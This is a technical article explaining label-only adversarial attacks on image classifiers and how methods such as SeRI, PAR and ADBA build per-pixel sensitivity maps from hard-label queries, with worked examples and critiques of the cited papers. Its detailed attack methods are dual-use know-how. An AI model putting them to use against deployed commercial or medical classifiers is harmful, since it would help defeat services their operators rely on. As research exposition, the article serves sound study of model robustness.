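# Per-pixel sensitivity maps of image classifiers from label-only queries

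## What can be measured when a classifier returns only a label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns the name of a class, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". It receives the image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, the list has 150,528 entries. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each class from this list and return the class with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie and the label changes.

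A very small change to an image can move it across that boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but returns "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a procedure for finding one is called an attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, while a targeted attack has to produce a class the attacker chose beforehand, which is usually much harder.

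Two measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. The l2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. If a perturbation moves one number by 3 and another by 4, its l2 norm is 5 and its l-infinity norm is 4. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite order. Moving all 150,528 numbers by 0.03 gives an l-infinity norm of only 0.03 but an l2 norm of about 11.6, whereas moving a single number from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both. An l2 limit therefore gives an attacker a reason to leave parts of the image unchanged, but an l-infinity limit does not. Interpreting a picture of where a perturbation falls requires knowing which norm the attack used.

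### Three levels of access

How an attacker searches for a perturbation depends on how much of the model they can access. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access. With full access, the attacker can compute gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass computes this for every pixel. With access to scores alone, the attacker can still estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change.

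The third level is label-only access, also known as hard-label or decision-based access, in which the user submits an image and sees only the top predicted class. The strict definition in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) excludes access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, scores and training data. This restriction is realistic because commercial services and medical imaging systems often withhold confidence scores on purpose. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices.

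Label-only attackers usually also have a query budget, a cap on the number of images they may submit. Providers charge for queries and limit how fast they can be sent, and Chen and colleagues point out that a system may treat a burst of nearly identical images as fraud. Yuan and colleagues test their attack at budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries per image.

Brightening one pixel slightly shifts all of a classifier's scores a little but almost certainly leaves the label unchanged, so a label-only query reveals almost nothing about that pixel. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes any measure of success computed from labels as a step function, flat nearly everywhere, with no slope for an optimiser to follow. Queries become informative only close to the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label, as *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) observes.

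### Boundary distance

Cheng and colleagues found a way to get a continuous quantity out of these discrete answers. Fix a direction d in the space of images, start from the original image x with label y, and move along d until the label changes. The distance covered is the boundary distance:

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which the label of x + r·d/|d| differs from y.

In a targeted attack, r is the distance along the ray at which the chosen class first appears. If no point on the ray qualifies, g(d) is infinite. Turning d slightly usually changes g(d) only slightly, so a search can minimize g(d) by descent.

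Two conventions in *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) can mislead readers who compare it with other papers. It uses "decision boundary" for the distance g(d), while most papers use the term for the surface. It also uses directions whose entries are all +1 or −1 and does not rescale them to length one, so its r is an l-infinity size. The definition above rescales d, so its r is an l2 length. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the l2 length is about 388 times the l-infinity size, 388 being the square root of the 150,528 entries.

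What g(d) depends on is easiest to see when the boundary is flat. Suppose that the classifier has margin m at the image and that the margin falls at a constant rate as the image changes. Let u be the vector pointing in the direction of fastest fall, with a length equal to the rate of fall in that direction. After a step of t times v, the margin is m − t(u·v), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. It reaches zero at t = m/(u·v), and the distance moved by then is

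g(v) = m|v| / (u·v), provided u·v is positive.

If u·v is zero or negative, the ray runs parallel to the boundary or away from it and never arrives.

In an image of only two pixels, with m = 10 and u = (3, 4), changing the first pixel alone, v = (1, 0), flips the label after 10/3, or about 3.33. Changing the second alone, v = (0, 1), flips it after 10/4, or 2.5. The shortest path to a flip runs along u and has length 10 × 5/25 = 2, changing the first pixel by 1.2 and the second by 1.6. Under the l-infinity norm, the smallest change that flips the label moves both pixels equally, by 10/7, or about 1.43 each.

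A short boundary distance can result from a small margin or from a margin that falls quickly in that direction, and a single distance cannot distinguish the two. Even a complete set of distances would not determine the margin's scale. A classifier with m = 100 and u = (30, 40) has ten times the margin of the first classifier but the same boundary distance in every direction, so no sequence of labels from these inputs would tell them apart.

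### Measuring the distance by binary search

A user with label-only access knows neither m nor u and has to find g(d) by trial, using binary search. The search starts with an interval that has the original label at the near end and a different label at the far end. The user halves the interval by querying its midpoint, which becomes the new near end if the label there is still the original and the new far end if it has changed.

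For the direction (1, 0) in the example, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 8. The label at 4 has changed, so the crossing lies between 0 and 4. The label is still the original at 2 and 3, has changed at 3.5, and is the original at 3.25, so five queries place the crossing between 3.25 and 3.5. After ten queries the interval has a length of 8/1,024, which fixes the distance to within 0.008. Each further query halves the remaining error, so a precise distance in one direction takes few queries. The total grows with the number of directions, and at ten queries each, a budget of 5,000 queries is enough for 500 distances.

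Often an attacker only needs to know which of two directions has the shorter distance to a label change, and finding this out can take fewer queries than measuring both distances. Wang and colleagues test both directions at the same radius. If the label changes along only one, that direction has the shorter distance. With a well-chosen first radius, the comparison takes four queries on average.

### What the search can miss

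g(d) is defined by the first change of label, but binary search guarantees only that it will find some change. For example, the label along a ray might be "cat" up to a distance of 2, "dog" from 2 to 3, "cat" again from 3 to 5, and "dog" from there on. A search on the interval from 0 to 8 begins at 4, finds "cat", and discards everything below 4. It ends at 5, though the true boundary distance is 2, and the labels it collected are not enough to detect the mistake.

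When Cheng and colleagues first measure a direction, they guard against this by scanning outward in small equal steps until the label changes, then searching only inside the last step. In the example, any step shorter than 1 will land in the first stretch of "dog", but a narrower stretch could fall between the points. Scanning also takes many queries, so once the attack has a distance for one direction, it searches for the next distance near that value. *Sign-OPT* (2019), a follow-up to that attack, acknowledges in a footnote that binary search alone works only within a small local region. Yuan and colleagues reduce queries further by testing each candidate direction at a single radius and discarding those that fail, though they note that a discarded direction might have succeeded at another radius.

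A ray can cross the decision boundary more than once. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) followed a network's output along straight lines between pairs of images. The network had 12 layers and classified images as ships or planes. Most lines crossed the boundary once, and some crossed it several times. Of the lines joining two correctly classified test images of ships, 11 per cent left the "ship" region on the way, so each crossed the boundary at least twice. This figure is a poor guide to how often repeated crossings spoil a search close to the original image, because the lines were far longer than a typical adversarial perturbation and the network was small, with two classes and 200 summary coefficients per image as input instead of pixels.

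A targeted attack typically starts from an image of the target class and searches along the line back to the original image. *Closing the Gap* (2023) points out that the boundary on this line may separate the target class from a third class. The search then finds where the target class begins, but the classifier may stop returning the original label much closer to the original image.

Some rays yield no distance. Yuan and colleagues built directions of +1 and −1 entries from images outside a randomly chosen target class and checked 200 radii along each. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, only 0.5 per cent of these directions reached the target class, compared with 10 per cent of directions built from images of the target class. A ray may also leave the allowed pixel range of 0 to 1 before it meets a boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and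 colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened to as many as 60 per cent of the sampled directions for an ordinary network, even though they were drawn from subspaces selected for having the boundary nearby.

### How flat real boundaries are

The linear formula is useful only if real boundaries are roughly flat. Paiton and colleagues studied this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They had full access to the networks. For each test image, they looked for a series of mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible, then used binary search to find the boundary along random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, with no sign that the nearest boundary points sat on isolated spikes. In ordinary networks, however, the boundary on average curved away from the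 image, so a slanting ray has farther to go than the formula predicts. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images as well as clean ones, made the boundary markedly flatter.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested the linear formula, which uses gradients to calculate distances to the boundary. It gave about half the true distance for images very near the boundary and fell short by a factor of 20 or more for others. But when they searched for the actual crossing along the direction given by the same gradients, they usually found it close to the true minimum distance, on average 1.06 times as far. This favours label-only measurement, which searches along the ray instead of extrapolating from the starting point. Curvature does not make a single measured distance less accurate, but it limits what one can infer from that distance about neighbouring directions.

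### The Boundary Attack

Before 2017, label-only attacks that needed no substitute model were limited to simple classifiers, mainly ones with a linear boundary or a convex region on one side of it. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first such attack to work on deep networks and natural photographs. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, for example pure noise, and moves it towards the original. At each step, the attack draws a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original constant, adds a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that roughly half of them preserve the wrong label, the rate expected beside a boundary that is nearly flat at that scale.

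On ResNet-50, a widely used network, the perturbations the attack found were about as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks. It needed about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool, one of those gradient-based attacks, needed 44 forward and backward passes. It also worked on two commercial recognition models from Clarifai, although most of the perturbations there were considerably larger. Ten runs on the same image converged on basically two different perturbations of similar size, so a pixel map that starts from such an attack can depend on the run, even when the classifier and image stay the same.

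Later attacks needed fewer queries, largely because they searched over g(d) directly, and some also considered where in the image the perturbation falls. *SeRI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares boundary distances to give every pixel a continuous sensitivity score, and displays the scores as a heatmap. The heatmap looks much like those that researchers with full access to a classifier draw from gradients, but it is computed from a few thousand labels. The distances inferred from those labels depend on both the margin and how quickly the margin falls.

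## How attacks define the sensitivity of an image region

An attack measures boundary distance along a direction in the space of images, and most directions change every pixel at once. To draw a map, the attack also needs a rule that assigns a number to each region. Attackers have used several such rules, most of which they call "sensitivity". Some are based on the image's content and others on the adversarial noise added to it.

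### Removing a region and measuring the score

Occlusion comes from research on explaining classifiers. The user covers a region of the image with a neutral value, such as grey, and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, define it for a region U as

occlusion(U) = z(x) − z(x with U covered),

where z is the logit, the raw score of the class before the network converts its scores to probabilities. A large positive value means that the content of U supported the label. Each region takes one forward pass through the network. Going pixel by pixel can take hours per image, so researchers often cover patches of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 pixels and accept a coarser map.

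Labels alone are a poor substitute for the scores, since covering one region often leaves the label unchanged even when the score falls.

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) tests the perturbation instead of the image's content. It starts from an adversarial example, such as a badger that a network labels "computer", and divides the picture into a grid. Removing the perturbation from one grid cell changes the scores of "badger" and "computer", and these changes measure the perturbation's effect in that cell. This test also needs scores, but its result can differ from that of occlusion because noise may be effective where the original content hardly mattered.

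*GRAPHITE* (2020), an attack on road-sign classifiers, lays an image of the target sign over the original sign, removes one patch of the overlay, and queries the classifier with many randomly transformed copies of the result. A patch's impact is how much its removal lowers the share of copies that receive the target label. This share gives a graded measure even though each query returns only a class. With 100 copies per patch, a grid of 64 patches would take 6,400 queries.

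The heatmap depends on the patch size and the starting point. Cutting out a single pixel would probably leave the share unchanged, which would make the heatmap useless, but 4×4 patches worked well on 32×32 images. When the attack instead started from the untouched original and added small pieces of the target sign, almost every patch scored about 0 per cent, because no single piece came close to changing the label.

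### Heatmaps borrowed from another model

An attacker can also compute the map on a surrogate, a model that does the same task and that they have full access to. In *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) do this with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer, then sums them into a heatmap. When they attack the target model, they perturb only the pixels at or above the heatmap's average. Computing the map requires no queries to the target, but the rest of the attack needs the target's probability for the top class.

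The method assumes that different classifiers have similar heatmaps. Xiang and colleagues found a large overlap among four well-known networks, which they attributed to the object being in the same place for each network. Restricting an attack on ResNet50 to the area marked by VGG16 cut the average number of queries from 35,770 to 19,124 for a method that estimates gradients, and from 452 to 405 for a random search. A random search that instead used a segmentation model to find the foreground needed 376. At least for random search, the saving may come mostly from finding the object, which requires no knowledge of how any classifier responds to it. *Sensitive region-aware black-box adversarial attacks* (2023) also relies on a transferable sensitivity map, and its attack uses the target's scores.

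All four networks in that comparison were convolutional, so they build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. In an example from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), a convolutional ResNet-18 and a Swin transformer give a snake the same label, but the ResNet-18 heatmap centres on the belly and the Swin heatmap on the head and tail. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows a similar mismatch for targeted attacks. VGG16 recognises a perturbation in one part of the image as a marmoset, while other models attend to very different parts when recognising a marmoset.

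These are single images, and comparisons over many images can mix the effects of the model with those of the mapping method. Stefani and colleagues find diffuse maps for convolutional networks and finer ones for transformers, but they use a different mapping method for each family. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) apply the same methods to several architectures, which they fitted to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Maps were typically stable when the same architecture was retrained, but they agreed only weakly across architectures, even those that predicted the ratings about equally well. Although these models predict ratings rather than classes, the result is evidence against assuming that models with similar outputs have similar maps.

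The mismatch can also be one-sided. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) made heatmaps on one network and tested them on others by revealing the hottest regions and recording the confidence. Maps from older convolutional networks worked well on every type of network, but maps from ConvNeXts, a newer convolutional family, did much worse on the older convolutional networks. A label-only attacker does not know the target's architecture, so cannot tell in advance whether a surrogate will suit it.

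### The size of the current perturbation

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, need neither scores nor a surrogate for their regional mask. They modify the Boundary Attack and start it from an image of the target class. At each step they compute

M = |X_adv − X_orig|,

the absolute difference between the current adversarial image and the original at every pixel. They multiply the next random sideways move by M, entry by entry, and rescale it to its former length. The attack thus makes larger changes where the two images still differ and leaves alone the regions where they already match.

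Brunner and colleagues tested the mask in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 15,000 queries each. The share of attacks that reached a sufficiently small perturbation rose from 33 to 44 per cent with the mask alone. Smooth noise patterns alone raised it to 57 per cent, and the two together raised it to 80 per cent. Adding gradients from a surrogate model raised it to 85 per cent. A badly matched surrogate only slows this attack, because its gradient only biases the random moves.

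However, the case for treating M as a map of the classifier's sensitivity is weak. At the start, M is the difference between two photographs and would be the same for any classifier. Labels affect it only later, by determining which moves the attack keeps. A pixel where the photographs agree exactly has a mask value of zero, so the masked moves never test it. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* uses a related idea, that important pixels tend to change more during an attack.

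### PAR's compression ratio

Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR) measures the sensitivity of image regions by querying the target model (*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, 2021). Shi, Han and colleagues designed it because label-only attacks on transformers start from very large random noise, much of which is unnecessary. The Boundary Attack shrinks the noise everywhere at a similar rate, so a few patches where the noise cannot be reduced limit the reduction everywhere else.

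Let z be the noise that changes the label of the image x. PAR's definition multiplies the noise inside one patch by a factor κ between 0 and 1 and leaves all other noise as it is. The patch's sensitivity is

κ-min = the smallest κ for which the image still receives a wrong label.

κ-min is the fraction of a patch's noise that has to stay to keep the image misclassified, so a high value means a sensitive patch. At 0, the attacker can delete all the noise in the patch, while at 1, the slightest reduction brings back the original label. Shi and colleagues call κ-min a compression ratio, although it measures how much noise stays.

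To illustrate the definition, they added Gaussian noise of growing strength to photographs until a small vision transformer misclassified them. The transformer divided each 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. For each of the 196 patches, they ran a binary search between full noise and none to find how much noise could be removed while the image stayed misclassified. The amount varied greatly from patch to patch, and in many patches all the noise could be removed. They also estimated how often each patch was responsible when a step of the Boundary Attack restored the original label. The resulting map largely matched the first, as they had predicted from their analysis.

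κ-min depends on the noise as well as on the classifier. Take the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, with margin m = 10 and slope u = (3, 4), and treat each pixel as a patch. Noise of (2, 2) lowers the margin by 6 through the first pixel and by 8 through the second. That makes 14, an excess of 4 over the 10 needed. The first pixel's contribution can therefore fall from 6 to 2, so its κ-min is 1/3. The second pixel's can fall from 8 to 4, so its κ-min is 1/2. With noise of (3, 1), the contributions are 9 and 4 and the excess is 3. The ratios become 2/3 and 1/4, and the ranking has reversed, although the image and the classifier are the same.

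In general, on a flat boundary, a patch that contributes c when the excess is e has

κ-min = 1 − e/c if c is greater than e, and 0 otherwise.

Noise that only just changes the label has almost no excess, so every patch that contributes noticeably has a ratio close to 1. As the noise grows, the ratios fall until they all reach 0. If 196 patches contribute equally, an excess of about half a per cent of the total is enough to make the whole map 0. Noise that grows in steps could easily overshoot by that much.

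This complicates Shi and colleagues' contrast between two kinds of network. On ResNet-101, a convolutional network, removing the noise affected the misclassification in only a few patches. On a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer, the ratios varied greatly across the image. They cite this as a reason existing label-only attacks struggle with transformers. The hybrid did need more starting noise, with a median l2 norm of 94.72 against 58.60 for ResNet-101. But a map with few sensitive patches could also come from starting noise that overshot the boundary by more. Comparing the networks themselves would require starting noise that overshoots the boundary by the same proportion on both.

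### PAR's cheaper search

At ten queries per patch, a full 14 by 14 map of κ-min takes 1,960 queries, more than many attackers can make. The attack therefore deletes all the noise in a patch and checks the label, which takes one query, rather than measuring κ-min.

PAR uses two grids to choose a patch. The magnitude mask holds the l2 norm of the noise in each patch, and the sensitivity mask starts with a 1 everywhere. PAR multiplies the two and tries removing the noise from the patch with the largest product, which is the noisiest patch where removal has not yet failed. If the label stays wrong, PAR keeps the deletion and updates the magnitude mask. If the original label returns, it restores the noise and sets that patch's entry in the sensitivity mask to 0.

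PAR's binary mask uses the opposite numbering to κ-min, so a 0 marks a sensitive patch. A 1 means either that PAR removed the patch's noise successfully or that it has not tried the patch yet, so the mask is hard to interpret without the record of queries.

When no candidates are left, PAR halves the side length of the patches, resets both masks, and starts again on the remaining noise. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, Shi and colleagues begin with patches of 56 by 56 and stop at 7 by 7, so the grid grows from 16 patches to 64, 256 and then 1,024. Testing every patch at every level would take 1,360 queries. Because each early success clears a large area, the search averaged only 203 queries on VGG-19 and 247 on a small transformer. Going down to single pixels used many more queries and left slightly more noise.

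Shi and colleagues use PAR mainly to prepare noise for another attack. On ILSVRC-2012, the standard version of ImageNet, the median l2 norm against ResNet-101 was 35.13 with HopSkipJumpAttack alone and 8.92 with PAR first. PAR had already brought it down to 9.19, so HopSkipJumpAttack reduced it only slightly further. On the hybrid, adding PAR lowered the median from 63.67 to 13.75. With SurFree, a stronger label-only attack, adding PAR lowered the median on ResNet-101 from 12.27 to 6.08. For two models trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, however, adding PAR to SurFree slightly raised the median, from 3.34 to 3.41 and from 0.95 to 1.01. Deleting noise patch by patch is most useful when the second attack alone would leave much of it in place.

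Some of PAR's published heatmaps show κ-min for the starting noise, and others show how much noise remains in each patch after the search. In the second kind, a patch can be dark because it was insensitive or because the noise in other patches could compensate for the removal of its own.

### When either of two patches is enough

Measuring patches one at a time can miss their effect when the noise is redundant. If the two-pixel classifier is given noise of (4, 3), each pixel lowers the margin by 12, which is enough on its own to overcome the margin of 10. Deleting the noise on either pixel alone therefore leaves the label wrong. Both pixels have a κ-min of 0, which suggests that neither matters, even though deleting the noise on both restores the original label.

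PAR starts with the first pixel because it carries more noise, and removes that noise successfully. It then tries to remove the second pixel's noise and fails, since nothing else is keeping the label wrong. PAR therefore marks the second pixel as sensitive and the first as insensitive, although they contributed equally. The opposite order would swap the marks. The order also affects the size of the final perturbation, which is 3 if PAR removes the first pixel's noise and 4 if it removes the second's. Removing the first pixel's noise raises the second pixel's κ-min from 0 to 10/12, or about 0.83, although the classifier and the noise on the second pixel have not changed. PAR never restores deleted noise, so an early choice constrains the rest of the search.

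Occlusion has the same weakness even when scores are available. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1, whose output is at its maximum. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so perturbation tests can underestimate the importance of both. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructs pairs of features that each suffice for the same output and tests whether an explanation gives them equal credit. κ-min treats the two pixels equally but gives them no credit, while PAR's search gives all the credit to one of them.

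The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits the credit when noise on either of two pixels is enough to change the label. Noise is added to one pixel at a time, and each pixel's score is averaged over all possible orders. The first pixel to receive noise changes the label and scores 1, and the other scores 0, so each averages 1/2 over the two orders. With 196 patches, an exact calculation has to consider all 2^196 subsets, so in practice researchers sample a limited number of orders.

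### SeRI's weights

*SeRI* objects that PAR's ratio and occlusion link a local change to the classifier's output without showing how that change affects the perturbation as a whole. Its own definition starts from a base perturbation d and looks for a set of weights S, each zero or greater, with one for every colour channel of every pixel. The weights should

minimize g(S∘d), subject to |S∘d| = |d|,

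where S∘d means that each entry of d is multiplied by its own weight, and g is the boundary distance. The second condition keeps the l2 norm fixed, so the weights can only move perturbation from one place to another. Because g depends on direction alone, it makes no difference how far the base perturbation overshoots the boundary.

For the redundant noise d = (4, 3), the best direction is u = (3, 4), which has the same length of 5. The weights are therefore 3/4 and 4/3, and the boundary distance falls from about 2.08 to 2. Neither weight is zero, and the definition doesn't depend on the order in which pixels are removed. But the weights still depend on the base perturbation, and both would be 1 if it were (3, 4). With 150,528 entries and only labels available, *SeRI* can only approximate these weights, which it does by strengthening and weakening the noise in one region at a time.

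### The definitions compared

| Measure | Source | Access to the target | Binary or graded | Relative to which perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score drop under occlusion | Stefani and colleagues | Scores | Graded | None; compares the image's content with a neutral value |
| Score change when a cell's noise is removed | *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* | Scores | Graded | A finished adversarial perturbation |
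| Patch impact under random transformations | *GRAPHITE* | Labels | Graded | The difference between the target image and the original |
| Surrogate heatmap | Xiang and colleagues | None for the map; full access to the surrogate | Binary after thresholding | None |
| Regional mask | Brunner and colleagues | Labels, to steer the attack | Graded | The current perturbation |
| κ-min | Shi and colleagues | Labels | Graded | The starting noise, with one patch scaled at a time |
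| PAR's sensitivity mask | Shi and colleagues | Labels | Binary | The noise left after earlier deletions |
| Sensitivity weights | *SeRI* | Labels | Graded | The base perturbation, with all entries reweighted together |

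## How SeRI builds a per-pixel map from label queries

*SeRI* approximates its 150,528 weights within a query budget by starting with large regions, scaling all the noise in a region by the same factor, and splitting the regions into smaller ones as the search proceeds. It decides whether a region should get more or less noise by using the method of comparing two directions from ADBA, which four of SeRI's five authors wrote.

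### The base attack and its share of the queries

SeRI starts from a base perturbation d that already changes the label, which another attack has to find first. The experiments use four base attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the orientation of the decision boundary from the labels of images near it. CGBA looks for boundary points along a semicircle in a two-dimensional slice of image space. RayS and ADBA search over directions whose entries are all +1 or −1.

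According to an online summary of *SeRI*, the base attack gets 80 per cent of the query budget and SeRI's reweighting gets the other 20 per cent. In the *SeRI* code, the user sets the two budgets separately, and the example command gives 800 queries to CGBA and 200 to SeRI.

SeRI multiplies each entry of d by a positive number, so it cannot reverse an entry's sign or add noise where the base attack left none. If the base attack brightened a pixel when darkening it would have helped, SeRI can reduce the brightening but cannot turn it into darkening.

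### One round of the search

SeRI keeps a list of non-overlapping regions that together cover the image. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick the region where the current perturbation has the largest l2 norm.
2. Make two altered copies of the perturbation, one with the noise in that region multiplied by 0.2 and one with it multiplied by 1.8. Rescale both copies to the l2 norm of the original.
3. Compare the boundary distances of the weakened, strengthened and unchanged perturbations, and keep the one with the shortest.
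4. Split the region into four and put the quarters on the list in its place.

The rounds continue until the queries run out. A pixel's weight is the product of all the factors it has received, including those from rescaling.

The rescaling slightly weakens all the other regions when the attacker strengthens one, and does the reverse when the attacker weakens one. It also gives the copies equal length, so the attacker can test them at the same radius.

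SeRI starts with the noisiest region because it has the most noise to remove if that noise turns out to be useless. Sensitivity-Aware Rescaling, the method in *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks*, instead treats heavy noise as a sign of importance and suppresses the noise elsewhere. SeRI uses the amount of noise only to choose which regions to test first, then uses the labels to determine whether each region keeps its noise.

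The list starts with one region, the whole image. Multiplying all the noise by 0.2 or 1.8 and then rescaling it gives back the original perturbation, so the three candidates are identical and querying them gives no information about sensitivity. SeRI therefore has to make its first split without knowing where the image is sensitive.

### Two rounds on a flat boundary

Suppose that the first split has produced four quadrants, that the noise in each has an l2 norm of 1, and that the classifier has margin m = 10. The whole perturbation then has norm √4 = 2. Let the quadrants contribute the following amounts to u·d, the rate at which the perturbation lowers the margin: 3 from the top left, 1 from the top right, and 0.5 from each of the bottom two. These add up to 5, so the boundary distance is

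g = m|d| / (u·d) = 10 × 2/5 = 4.

All four quadrants are equally noisy, so SeRI could pick any of them. Suppose it picks the top left. Strengthening that quadrant raises u·d to 1.8 × 3 + 2 = 7.4 and the norm to √(1.8² + 3), or about 2.50, which gives a boundary distance of 3.38. Weakening it lowers u·d to 2.6 and the norm to about 1.74, which gives a distance of 6.71. SeRI keeps the strengthened version. After rescaling, the top left has a weight of 1.44 and the other quadrants have 0.80.

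SeRI now splits the top left quadrant into quarters. If the noise there is spread evenly, each quarter has a norm of 0.72, so SeRI next picks one of the three untouched quadrants, which each have a norm of 0.80. In this example, it picks the bottom right.

| Round | Region tested | g if weakened | g if unchanged | g if strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | 6.71 | 4.00 | 3.38 |
| 2 | Bottom right | 3.28 | 3.38 | 3.73 |

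Weakening works better this time. The weights are now 1.57 for the top left, 0.87 for both the top right and bottom left, and 0.17 for the bottom right.

With one weight per quadrant, the shortest possible boundary distance is 3.09, reached with weights of 1.85, 0.62, 0.31 and 0.31. Two rounds have therefore achieved almost 80 per cent of the possible reduction. However, a perturbation close to the best available can still have weights that form a misleading map. Here, the bottom two quadrants contribute equally, but one has five times the weight of the other because SeRI has not tested it yet.

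The next round would test the bottom left and weaken it, and the round after that would test the top right and leave it unchanged. The weights would then be 1.73 for the top left, 0.96 for the top right and 0.19 for each of the bottom two, with a boundary distance of 3.15. These weights are in the correct order, but the values are still approximate.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

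The table gives exact distances, which a label-only attacker does not have. Measuring all three candidates by binary search would take about ten queries each, or 30 per round. Wang and colleagues avoid most of these queries by testing only which candidate is better.

ADBA stores a radius r at which the current best direction is known to change the label, so the true boundary distance in that direction is at most r. Each round starts by testing both new candidates at r, which takes two queries. If neither changes the label, the round ends and ADBA keeps the current direction. If only one does, the round ends and that candidate replaces the current direction.

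If both candidates change the label, r was too large to separate them, and ADBA tries a smaller radius. If neither changes the label there, it tries a radius between the two. It goes on narrowing the interval until exactly one candidate changes the label, and that candidate must have the shorter boundary distance. The successful radius becomes the new r. If the interval shrinks below a set tolerance first, ADBA returns the first candidate by default. (The printed pseudocode updates the interval in a slightly different order, which would discard the upper half too early. The order described here follows the text and diagrams.)

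In the example, SeRI starts with r = 4. At that radius, the strengthened top left changes the label and the weakened one does not, so the first round ends after two queries. ADBA keeps r at 4 because it has not measured the new distance, which is 3.38. In the second round, both versions of the bottom right change the label at 4. Neither does at 2 or 3. At 3.5 only the weakened version does, so ADBA selects it after eight queries and lowers r to 3.5.

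Eight is more than usual. Wang and colleagues calculate the average by supposing that each candidate has a probability a of changing the label at the tested radius, independently of the other. The probability that exactly one of them does is

a(1 − a) + (1 − a)a = 2a(1 − a),

which is highest, at 1/2, when a is 1/2. The best radius to test is thus the median of the likely boundary distances. Each test then has an even chance of settling the matter, so it takes two tests on average. At two queries per test, that makes four.

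To estimate the median of the boundary distances below the current radius r, the SeRI paper fits a curve to distances measured on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. Most of the distances below r were close to it, and the curve puts their median at about 0.73r. After two successes at r, the next test should therefore be at about 0.73r rather than 0.5r.

The calculation assumes that the two distances are independent and have the same distribution. Wang and colleagues support the second assumption with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. They report a p-value below 0.000001 and interpret it as agreement, but a small p-value in this test is evidence that the distributions differ. The query counts are better support. Across six ImageNet networks, the version that uses the median averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round, and the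 version that halves the interval averaged 4.3 to 4.8. These averages include rounds that ended after two queries because neither candidate was an improvement.

Those counts come from ADBA's search, where the two candidates reverse the sign of the noise in different blocks. SeRI's candidates are opposite changes to the same region, so their boundary distances are unlikely to be independent. On a flat boundary, at most one of them can improve on the original. Every such round would take two queries if r were exact, but a loose r can make it take many more. The online summary also gives about four queries per round for SeRI.

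### When the winner is worse than the original

ADBA compares the candidates with each other and with the stored radius r, but never directly with the current best direction. If r is loose, both candidates can pass the test at r even though both are worse than the current best direction.

This could happen in the second round of the example if SeRI picks the top right quadrant instead of the bottom right. Weakening it would give a boundary distance of 3.48 and strengthening it 3.55, so the best choice is to leave it unchanged, at 3.38. But r is still 4, and both candidates change the label at that radius. ADBA then compares them at 3.5, where only the weakened version changes the label, and returns that version. The recorded radius has fallen from 4 to 3.5, while the true boundary distance has risen from 3.38 to 3.48. The map now ranks the top right below both bottom quadrants, though that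 quadrant contributes twice as much as either of them.

Wang and colleagues knowingly left this comparison out of ADBA, and also tested a version that includes it. With the comparison, the average number of queries rose from 769 to 843 on ResNet-50 and from 768 to 909 on a vision transformer, and slightly fewer attacks succeeded. An attacker therefore does better to accept an occasional bad step. But a bad step also produces a wrong weight, so saving queries may not be worth it for someone who wants a map.

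According to the online summary, SeRI comes with a proof that the boundary distance never increases from one round to the next. This is true if each round keeps the best of the three candidates. If SeRI uses ADBA's comparison unchanged, only the recorded radius is certain not to increase. A binary search on the current perturbation before each comparison would extend the guarantee to the boundary distance. In the example, this search would reduce r to 3.38. Neither version of the top right quadrant would then change the label, so the quadrant would keep its noise.

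### How the two factors shape the weights

On a flat boundary, the outcome of an exact comparison depends on two shares. Let p be the region's share of the perturbation's squared l2 norm, and q its share of u·d. Multiplying the region's noise by k then multiplies the boundary distance by

√(1 + (k² − 1)p) / (1 + (k − 1)q).

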